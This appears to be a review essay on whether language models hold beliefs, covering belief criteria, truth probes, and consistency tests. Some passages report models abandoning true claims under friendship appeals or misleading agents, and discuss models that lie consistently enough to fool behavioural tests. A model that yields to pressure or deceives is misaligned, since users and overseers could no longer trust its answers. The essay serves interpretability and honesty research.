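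Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they doubt that its situation rules out representation. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activations. A clever enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Many newer models also take in images. However, the causal chain passes on people's mistakes, including the Great Wall myth.

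### Four criteria

If beliefs are internal representations, researchers need a way to recognise them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because its behaviour provides less evidence than a person's would (it can't collect on a bet, for instance), whereas researchers can inspect and alter its activations at will. The usual tool is a truth probe, a small classifier trained to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true or false. The criteria test whether what the probe has found counts as a belief.

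The accuracy criterion requires the probe's readings to match the truth reasonably well on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the model has degrees of belief, they should score well under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The criterion is needed because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs lead to success in a way that false ones generally don't. But a probe can be accurate without detecting a belief, because many other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. For example, a true sentence about geography is usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners.

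Coherence requires the readings of a model's beliefs to be consistent. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. The readings should also extend to logical combinations, so a method that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should work on the two joined by "and". Theories of rational belief generally require coherence, and without it we couldn't describe the model as seeing the world in roughly one way. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model that believes it is even must disbelieve that it is odd. However, passing the test doesn't show that a representation is of what is true, because a representation of what is true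 according to a 2005 astronomy textbook could pass as easily.

Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way on every subject, so that one method of decoding works for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein give a largely practical reason for it. We want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers we don't know, and a probe that we can check only on cities is useful for other subjects only if the model represents truth the same way there. Uniformity can't be enough by itself, because a model could also have a uniform way of representing whether a sentence contains the word "not".

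Finally, use requires the model to tend to rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, when choosing its output. This comes from the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, and researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. But models use many representations that aren't beliefs, such as whether a noun is plural. It is also hard to say in advance what a belief should make a model do, since an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the facts but would behave quite differently.

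Each criterion is meant to exclude non-beliefs that satisfy the others. For example, early probes were accurate on plain statements but failed when researchers added negated ones, a failure of coherence that a test of accuracy had missed.

### True, or widely accepted?

Accuracy is especially hard to test on disputed claims. To score a probe, researchers need sentences they know to be true or false, which rules out most of philosophy and economics, claims about the future, and any science that isn't fully settled. Herrmann and Levinstein would exclude, for example, "humans have free will" and "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity". They acknowledge that these are among the questions on which we would most like to know what a model thinks.

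One representation might mark a sentence as true, while another marks it as accepted by experts. Both could score 100% on a test of a thousand settled facts, because a fact is considered settled largely because experts accept it. The two would differ on sentences where experts are divided or mistaken, but the test doesn't include any.

Popular myths, such as the one about the Great Wall, help a little because they separate truth from popularity. We can't separate truth from expert opinion in the same way, because we would need claims that we know to be true but that experts reject. Training a model only on text from before 1900 wouldn't solve this problem. If the model marked an old scientific error as true, it might believe the error or might only be recording what scientists of the time accepted.

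### Accuracy or reasonableness?

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, and admit that this may be more appealing philosophically. They chose accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test, and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, explain success. This requirement may seem unfair to a model that learned from false text, since developers choose what it reads and could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon.

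Lewis took the other side, writing that an interpreter should ascribe to a person even "those errors which we think we would have made" given the same evidence and training. This standard fits some models better. Krestnikov's models usually favoured a false rule when most solutions in the corpus followed it. A student taught from that corpus would probably have learned the false rule too, and we would say the student believed it. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially made data.

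For an ordinary corpus, it is hard to say what credence would be reasonable. Suppose sixty passages give the number of planets as eight and forty give it as nine. A reader who starts undecided between the two, and treats the writers as independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time, should multiply the odds on eight by 1.5 for each passage that gives eight and divide them by 1.5 for each that gives nine. The final odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But if the sixty all copied one textbook and the forty all copied another that is equally reliable, the odds are even. The reasonable credence in eight could therefore be 0.5 or 0.9997 depending on who copied from whom, which nobody knows for most of the internet.

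The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy to find the representation, just as someone learning to interpret a foreign speaker would start with statements about whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. They can then use the representation to discover false beliefs, so a model could still count as believing the Great Wall myth. This works only if the representation means the same thing on disputed questions as on settled ones. Uniformity therefore matters most on disputed questions, where it is hardest to check.

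### Does the inside need the outside?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can identify beliefs without much more evidence about how a model behaves in different settings. They share the worry about rival labels such as "widely believed by experts". They also point to what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and plan the whole defence around it without believing it. Acceptances guide action and have to be fairly coherent, so a representation of what a model accepts could meet all four criteria.

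We normally tell belief from acceptance by watching people in different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. A probe that has learned only to sort true sentences from false ones cannot show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it. It also cannot show whether the model's beliefs are fragmented, with different ones active in different contexts, as might be true of the model that repeats retracted findings.

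Friedman and Duede borrow a lesson from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that studying an ostrich feather in isolation would never lead anyone to the idea of flight. Krakauer and colleagues also described research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had been stimulating the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals were mostly for communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

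The best reply is that behaviour is just as ambiguous. A model that consistently lies about the number of planets gives the same answers as one that is mistaken, and if it lies well enough, more conversations won't expose it. Goldstein and Levinstein expect more progress from internal evidence because we have complete access to a model's internals and comparatively little behaviour to interpret. Besides, the criterion of use already requires an effect on behaviour.

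Researchers could combine the two by varying the stakes and the evidence in a prompt and recording the probe's reading each time. A reading that changes with the evidence but not with the stakes looks like a belief, while one that changes with the stakes looks more like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in its own right. They want to keep internal methods but stop treating them as the main part of the account. Their argument does succeed against anyone who would call a representation a belief because it sorts a list of settled facts correctly.

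### When there may be no answer

All of these accounts allow that on some questions a model has no determinate belief. For Schwitzgebel, this happens when the model has only part of the pattern. Chalmers takes a stable wrong answer as a sign of a false belief, but when the answer depends on the prompt, the natural reading is that the model makes different judgements at different times. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the more general possibility that models are so unlike the minds we know that there is no fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. We might then do better to design new concepts.

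An older argument, from W. V. Quine and developed by Davidson, is that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might explain everything a system does equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this to Chalmers's long-term goal of "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. If more than one record fits all the evidence, the choice between them depends on the interpreter, not the system. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the interpretive approach or find constraints strict enough to leave only one record.

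The toy model of the planets had a milder form of the problem. Its answers fitted several different credences, but further questions, such as ones about Neptune, might distinguish between them. Quine's worry is that some rival accounts of what a system believes would fit its answers to every further question. Someone who agrees with Fodor that beliefs are internal states can hope to settle the matter by examining the model's activations, if they contain such states.

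Having no determinate belief is different from being unsure. A person with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is in a definite state, and will take a bet on heads at better than even odds and refuse one at worse. A model that says it prefers waffles in one conversation and eggs in the next may have no such state. In that case neither answer is a lie, although the same model could still lie about something on which it has a determinate belief, such as the capital of France.

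## Belief as a stable answer across prompts

The simplest proposal for attributing beliefs to language models is that a model believes P if it consistently affirms P and what follows from P, however the question is worded, on related questions and each time it answers. This builds on the contrast between always naming Paris as the capital of France and wavering between waffles and eggs. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems whose developers keep the activations private.

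Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this proposal in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They adopt Schwitzgebel's condition that the model consistently outputs P when asked directly, and they treat coherent belief as a trait that a model can show with varying consistency over a given set of questions. They can then say that a model has coherent beliefs about birds without claiming anything about its inner states. They admit that question-answering gives a narrow view and that consistency on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

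### Kinds of consistency

A model should give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" should lead to the same television network. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard test in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born, and tried them on BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. Even when choosing from a list of suitable answers, the best model gave matching answers to two versions of a question only 61% of the time. It was right on the original wording in 48% of cases and on every wording in just under 30%.

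Irrelevant context shouldn't change the answer either. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put neutral sentences in front of questions. For example, they told a model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP Rosalía released in 2019. Across 16 models, answers that stayed the same were more often correct. On arithmetic word problems, this stability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.86 for agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. On statistics questions the AUROC was only 0.60, so a stable answer is sometimes barely more likely to be right than an unstable one.

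A model's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 1. If a token must be either red or blue, a model that gives "red" a probability of 0.7 should give "blue" 0.3. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested three small models on such pairs. The sums differed from 1 by two to ten times as much as rewording a sentence changed the models' answers. In a simulation where AI agents tell one another how likely a claim is, one model's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.18 on average.

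Stronger models have largely overcome this problem. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven recent ones passed simple sum-to-one checks almost everywhere. Potash then set a harder task, in which the probability of a claim depended on something the model had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful. The direct answer should then satisfy

P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim if careless).

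GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average errors of less than two percentage points. The average errors for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were larger and equal to each other. GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the error. GLM might therefore have a coherent view, even though its answers vary with the wording. Gemini's errors persisted in all three wordings, and no single set of credences fits its answers.

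Consistency also covers logical consequences. A model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should agree that blackbirds have wings. Ward and colleagues asked models about many such triples and scored only those where the model accepted both premises. Some models were much more coherent than others, and coherence was only loosely related to model size.

Finally, a belief should persist when challenged. A model that gives Madrid as the capital of Spain shouldn't switch to Barcelona because a user says that friends should trust each other. Researchers put similar pressure on models they have trained to accept a false claim.

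### Neighbouring facts

Repeating a question is a poor test of how firmly a model holds its answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For example, it correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The researchers then added misleading context, such as a group of other AI agents who all named Jacob Palis, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

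They suspected that the fragile answers were isolated facts with little else in the model to support them. To find out, they took 2,000 questions from existing datasets and gave each about eight neighbours, which covered things one would need to know first, things that follow from the answer, and related topics. Their score for neighbourhood consistency is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. Suppose a model is always right on the main question, right 90% of the time on one neighbour and right 40% of the time on another. The score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

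The score predicted how stable an answer would be. Xu and colleagues took questions that each of four models had always answered correctly and exposed the model to one piece of misleading talk from other agents. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by 11 to 19% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 23 to 29% on the 35% with the lowest. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes made things worse.

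However, the score is an awkward measure of belief because it counts correct answers rather than answers that agree with one another. A model that believed the Great Wall myth and everything that follows from it would score zero. Xu and colleagues also left out facts that change over time, so their results provide little evidence about outdated claims.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how stable a belief is against the other claims a model doesn't reject, whether true or false. The measure is the proportion of those claims that the model could take as given and still hold the belief. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but its belief about Oslo is more fragile if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The paper estimates stability with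 truth probes in 12 models, on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Among equally strong beliefs, the less stable ones changed more under challenge in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

### Talking a model out of arithmetic

Some beliefs should survive almost any conversation. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would undermine all counting and measurement, so a person who can't answer a clever argument against it will usually suspect that the argument is wrong. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether 16 models, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, hold any beliefs this firmly. The researchers tried to persuade each model that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5.

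In conversations of up to 20 turns, the researchers told the model that its convictions were only patterns in its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it and criticised its way of arguing. They never offered evidence about the claim. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty or played along with an explicit hypothetical. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted the model as giving way if it did so even once.

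By that standard, every model gave way. Those from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship could be enough. Some newer models resisted those appeals but yielded to sceptical arguments, such as the claim that a system has no right to reject any particular claim if it can't check its own reasoning without relying on it. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these models have no bedrock beliefs, only "argument all the way down".

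That conclusion goes further than the data. One lapse in five runs shows that a model can give way, but not how often it does, and the study doesn't separate models that declared the Earth flat from those that suspended judgement. Nobody tested people with the same conversations, and none of the 16 models is a current flagship. The models also rejected the falsehood again at the start of each new conversation, because talking to a model doesn't change its weights. In Chalmers's terms, a model that gave way may have changed its judgement while keeping its standing belief.

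### Changing an answer for good reason

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when other agents disagree. Suppose it puts the odds on Viana at 99 to 1, and the agents who name Palis are each right nine times in ten. One such agent should divide the odds by nine, to 11 to 1. Three who reached their views independently should bring the odds down to about 1 to 7, and the model should switch to Palis. If the three copied one another, they count as one. Some of the collapse that Xu and colleagues observed may therefore be reasonable deference to agents who seemed to provide evidence.

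By contrast, an appeal to friendship is no evidence about the shape of the Earth. Sceptical arguments are a harder case, because philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can justify their own reasoning without circularity. A student who suspends judgement about the external world in a seminar still looks both ways before crossing the road. Sokol and colleagues would answer that someone with a core belief concedes the argument but keeps the belief.

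A better test than steadiness alone is whether evidence moves a model's confidence in the right direction and by a sensible amount. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. According to Bayesian theories of belief, supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim, conflicting evidence should lower it and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. On science questions, the averages were as follows.

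| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting, plus some contradictions of it | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should. Conflicting evidence lowered confidence only a little, and irrelevant evidence lowered it more. When supporting evidence was also present, conflicting evidence made almost no difference. But on school mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

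These models are old, and the measure doesn't match the Bayesian rules. It records confidence in whichever answer the model gives, whereas the rules concern confidence in one fixed claim. If a model went from 90% sure of "eight" to 90% sure of "nine", the measure would show no change, even though the model's confidence in "eight" had fallen to 10% or less. GPT-3.5 may have become more confident on the mathematics problems because it had adopted the answer that the misleading evidence supported.

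### Eight planets in one answer, nine in another

Suppose a model answers "eight" when asked plainly how many planets there are, but "nine" in some other setting. It could have no belief about the number, two beliefs, or one belief that it expresses differently. To tell which, we need to know how the second prompt differed and what else the model writes in that setting.

If the second prompt asked for the answers to a school quiz from 1998, the model probably has one belief. It can explain that astronomers changed the definition of a planet in 2006, and it answers "eight" if asked about today's definition mid-quiz. If a stray sentence about tourists is enough to change "eight" to "nine", and its answers to follow-up questions change just as easily, the model has no determinate belief about the number of planets.

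A model might instead have two beliefs, each active in its own context. In discussions of astronomy, it might say there are eight planets, name Neptune as the outermost and count five beyond the Earth. When helping with a children's story, it might say there are nine, name Pluto as the outermost and count six beyond the Earth, with no sign that it is adapting to the story. If each set of answers is stable in its own setting and the model never connects the two, then describing it as having two beliefs predicts its answers better than the alternatives do.

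A few related facts contradict the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. From there, a person with normal eyesight can distinguish two points only if they are roughly 100 kilometres apart, and the wall is a few metres wide. A model might repeat the myth however the question is worded and still, when asked to work through those figures, conclude that nobody could see the wall. Such a model would not have a stable belief, even though it answers the familiar question consistently.

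Even if a model answers that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street however the question is worded and however much it is pressured, this doesn't show whether it takes Holmes for a real person. Asking whether the 1891 census recorded him might show this. If the model answers that the census couldn't have recorded Holmes because he is a fictional character, then its stable answer about his address expresses a belief about Conan Doyle's stories.

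### Passing without believing

Very simple procedures can pass some of these tests. Elazar and colleagues included a rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation. It was right only 23% of the time but perfectly consistent across paraphrases. Imel and Qi point out that a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every statement always satisfies the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Follow-up questions expose such procedures, since a rule that names the same network for every programme can't produce sensible answers about the programmes themselves.

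It is harder to rule out that the model is performing a role well. A model playing a flat-earther can give the same answer in every wording, draw the consequences and keep to its answer when challenged. Ward and colleagues accept this because they are describing the character a model presents, not what lies behind it. That is reasonable for predicting what a chatbot will say, but it doesn't help detect lies, since a skilled liar would be just as consistent. One remedy is to ask again when the model has no reason to perform, as the honesty benchmark MASK does with its neutral questions about belief. This exposes a role that the prompt created, but not one that the model keeps up everywhere.

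Post-training can also make a model's answers uniform whether or not there is a view behind them. In a supplement to the first version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 held firm on all five claims through 65 turns. They then instructed it to be "friendly" and argued with it at length about the Moon landing, until it withdrew its claim and offered a credence of 50%. They took this as a sign that its earlier firmness was a trained habit and not a worldview. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from one model and one claim, and the long argument may have influenced the model as much as the instruction to be friendly.

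The later version of the paper is more cautious and allows that a commitment acquired in post-training could be as central as one acquired in pre-training. Children learn their multiplication tables by drill and still believe them. Whether a model believes a drilled answer depends on how far the commitment extends beyond that answer. Suppose raters reward a model for saying that there are eight planets. There is good reason to say the model believes this if it also starts to name Neptune as the outermost planet and resists kinds of pressure that its developers never trained it against. If it says "eight" but still names Pluto as the outermost planet, it has learned only how to answer one question.

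## Belief as an internal marking of truth

A model may give the same answer however it is asked because its developers trained it to, or because it plays the same role everywhere, and asking more questions won't reveal this. A different proposal is that a model believes P if its activations mark P the way they mark other claims it treats as true, and if it relies on that mark when it writes. Researchers look for the mark with truth probes.

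### How to build a probe

A researcher starts with a list of statements that are clearly true or clearly false, about half of each, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Japan". As the model processes each statement, software records the model's activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because that is the only point where the model has processed the whole statement. Each statement becomes a list of several thousand numbers with the label "true" or "false".

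The researcher then trains a linear classifier on these lists. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. If there were only two activations, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 1 and the probe's reading would be 0.73. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements get readings near 1 and false ones near 0, while the language model stays unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the reading depends on how far a statement's activations lie along that direction.

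A classifier with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred statements, so researchers have to test it on statements it hasn't seen. Statements about another subject are a harder test than new statements about cities, because patterns specific to geography won't help the classifier. Researchers usually repeat the procedure at many layers and keep the layer where the classifier works best.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential early version in 2023. They collected true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, instead of a linear classifier, on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

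### Probes without labels

Labels are a problem on exactly the questions where people disagree. If the labelers share a popular mistake, the probe will learn to reproduce it. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labels, using the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

They took a list of yes-or-no questions and turned each into a pair of texts. One text, x⁺, contained the question with the answer "yes", and the other, x⁻, contained the same question with "no". The model read both, and the researchers recorded its activations. They then subtracted the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no". Without this step, a probe could give 1 to every text that ends in "yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "no" without regard to the question. Finally, they trained a linear probe to minimise this loss, averaged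 over the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises a probe whose two readings don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always reading 0.5, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither reading is near zero. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 get a penalty of 0.01 from the first term and 0.04 from the second, and readings of 1 and 0 get no penalty.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to give wrong answers. The method therefore seemed able to recover correct information stored in a model even when the model's output was false.

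But the loss has no term for truth, so a probe can minimize it by tracking what most people say. If most people say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a probe for common opinion reads 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", while a probe for truth reads 0 and 1, and both have zero loss. A probe for falsehood also has zero loss, because swapping the two readings changes neither term. The method therefore needs outside information to determine which end of the scale means "true".

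Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this happens in practice. They proved that any property that divides the questions in two can give a perfect score. They then added the word "banana" to some film reviews and "shed" to others, and the probes often sorted the reviews by the added word rather than by whether they were positive. When the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes could end up detecting Alice's opinion.

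The loss also penalises doubt, even when the doubt is coherent. A model with a credence of 0.6 that there are eight planets, and 0.4 that there aren't, has consistent degrees of belief. A probe that reported them faithfully would incur a penalty of 0.16 for indecision, so training favours a probe that turns the doubt into certainty. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) accepts that 50% can be a coherent belief about a coin toss, but still calls for probes to be decisive so that they reveal as much as possible about the model's internal state.

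The same paper proposes training several probes at once, on different layers, on many wordings of each claim and on groups of related claims. Related claims can rule out some probes that track something other than truth. If a third of writers affirm both P and Q, a third only P, and a third only Q, then two thirds affirm P and two thirds affirm Q, but only one third affirm both. A probe for majority opinion would mark P true, Q true and "P and Q" false, which is a contradiction. This test detects such a probe only where majority opinion contradicts itself. People who say that the Solar System has nine planets also say that Pluto is the outermost, so a probe for what they say would pass.

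### The word "not"

The early probes failed a much simpler test. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which were over 80% accurate on plain statements. On statements containing "not", such as "Lima is not in Japan", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Someone who believes that Lima is in Peru can tell that "Lima is not in Peru" is false, so the classifiers had not found a general mark of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method of Burns and colleagues also failed to generalise in basic ways.

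Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark proposed a fix in 2023. They prepared simple, unambiguous statements about subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. When they plotted the activations of Llama models, true and false statements formed separate clusters, but in some cases the direction from false to true was quite different for plain and negated statements. A probe trained on both kinds transferred better to new subjects. The direction of their simplest probe was the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Shifting the model's activations along that direction could make it treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

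Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure more fully in 2024. They found that two directions are at work. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a part that depends on the subject, the activations are roughly

t × G + t × s × P

where *G* is a general truth direction and *P* is a direction whose meaning flips when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell the two apart, because *s* is always +1, so it learns the direction *G* + *P*. If *G* and *P* are at right angles, its reading is proportional to

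t × (|G|² + s × |P|²).

The two parts, *G* and *P*, add together on plain statements but oppose each other on negated ones. If they are equally long, the reading on a negated statement is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *P* is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false. Accuracies between 40% and 60% are roughly what we would expect if the two nearly cancel.

The formula also suggests that *P* represents whether the city and the country go together, whether or not the sentence is negated. The product t × s is +1 for both "Lima is in Peru" (true and plain) and "Lima is not in Peru" (false and negated), and −1 for both sentences that pair Lima with Japan. GPT-J's answer that Google owns Bell Labs came from a similar association between names. Bürger and colleagues removed *P* by training their probe on plain and negated statements together, and it distinguished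 true statements from false ones with about 94% accuracy. They found the same two directions in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

### Testing for all four criteria

A probe that handles "not" correctly passes one test of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein's other three criteria are accuracy, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*.

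They placed linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to. An attention head is a small component that fetches information from earlier positions. Each layer has many heads, and each adds a little to the stream. The probes were "controlled", which in this field usually means that researchers compare a probe with an identical one trained on meaningless labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the probes are doing the learning themselves, and the model may not represent anything of interest.

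Large models did well on accuracy, as their activations strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use, because their later behaviour changed reliably when Mendozza and Søgaard shifted the activations along a probe's direction. The second finding matters more for belief because it means that the model uses the information. But shifting activations in almost any meaningful direction will change what a model writes. To show that the probe's direction works like a belief, researchers would have to show that the shift has the same effects as a change of belief. For example, a model that stopped believing umbrellas keep people dry might recommend using a newspaper in the rain instead.

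Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They used calibrated probes, whose readings of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time, and also applied probes trained on one dataset to another. Calibration matters because the laws of probability don't apply to raw scores. If an uncalibrated probe reads 0.9 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation, the model may be incoherent or the probe's scale may be wrong. After calibration, any remaining incoherence is less likely to come from the probe.

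Uniformity depended on the probes' training data. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. A probe trained only on cities can succeed by detecting which names go together, whereas one trained on many subjects has to find something they share. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that requiring uniformity makes sense if one is looking for a single representation of belief, and these results suggest there may be one. But true statements about cities, numbers and medical treatments also tend to be widely accepted, so the probes may be detecting acceptance rather than truth.

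The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. The paper concludes that these heads fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, which roughly holds that a state is a belief if it plays a few basic parts of a belief's causal role. This is a fair reading of the evidence, and it supports the view that large models have something like beliefs about settled facts. Moderate coherence leaves more room for doubt on questions where the training text contradicts itself.

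### What a probe reads when writers disagree

On settled facts, true sentences also tend to state what most people say, use likely wording, and make claims that appear many times in the model's training text. A probe trained on such facts could have learned to detect truth or any of the other three properties.

Likelihood is the easiest to check, because the model computes it. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about one in a thousand, and twenty give about one in a million, whether or not the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell noted this problem, along with the effect of rare words. Negation can also make a false sentence more likely than a true one. After "Paris is not in", a model may well give "France" a higher probability than "Japan", although "France" makes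 the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on text with likely and unlikely endings were a poor substitute for probes trained on true and false statements. This is good evidence that probes can detect more than likelihood.

A researcher could use the myth about the Great Wall to separate all four properties. Suppose most of a model's corpus repeats the myth, but the model has inferred that it is false. The researcher could then test a probe on the four sentences below. In the last column, a claim counts as familiar if it appears often in the corpus, in any wording.

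| Sentence | If the probe reads truth | If it reads common opinion | If it reads likelihood | If it reads familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | Low | High | High | High |
| The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. | High | Low | High | High |
| An observer on the lunar surface can make out China's ancient fortifications. | Low | High | Low | High |
| The Severn Bridge is not visible from the Moon. | High | High | Low | Low |

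The first and third sentences make nearly the same claim, but the third is worded unusually, so a large gap between their readings would suggest that the probe tracks how likely the wording is. Few people have written about seeing the Severn Bridge from the Moon, though nearly everyone would agree that it is impossible, so a low reading for that sentence would suggest that the probe responds to how familiar a claim is. A real test would need many sentences about many myths in each row, since a single sentence can get an odd reading for many reasons.

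If the model believes the myth, however, the table doesn't distinguish a probe for the model's beliefs from a probe for common opinion, because both will give the same readings. Readings of high, low, high, high could mean that the probe has found what people say, or that it has found what the model mistakenly believes.

To distinguish a belief from a record of common opinion, a researcher could train copies of a small model on corpora that differ in two ways. In some, 20% of the passages about the wall would repeat the myth, and in others 80%. Half of the corpora would also include the facts about eyesight and the width of the wall, in documents that never mention the Moon. A record of common opinion should change with the percentage but not with the addition of these facts. A belief might also change somewhat with the percentage, since testimony is evidence, but it should respond to the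 facts too. The weakness of this design is that a small model might have the belief and still fail to connect it to the facts.

An easier version would change only the prompt. One prompt could report a survey in which 95% of people said that the wall is visible from the Moon. Another could report that astronauts on the Moon looked for the wall and couldn't see it. The survey should raise a reading of common opinion more than a reading of belief, and the astronauts' report should lower the reading of belief more than the reading of common opinion. Context and persona can shift truth directions for other reasons, so the researcher would need to compare each prompt with neutral text of the same length.

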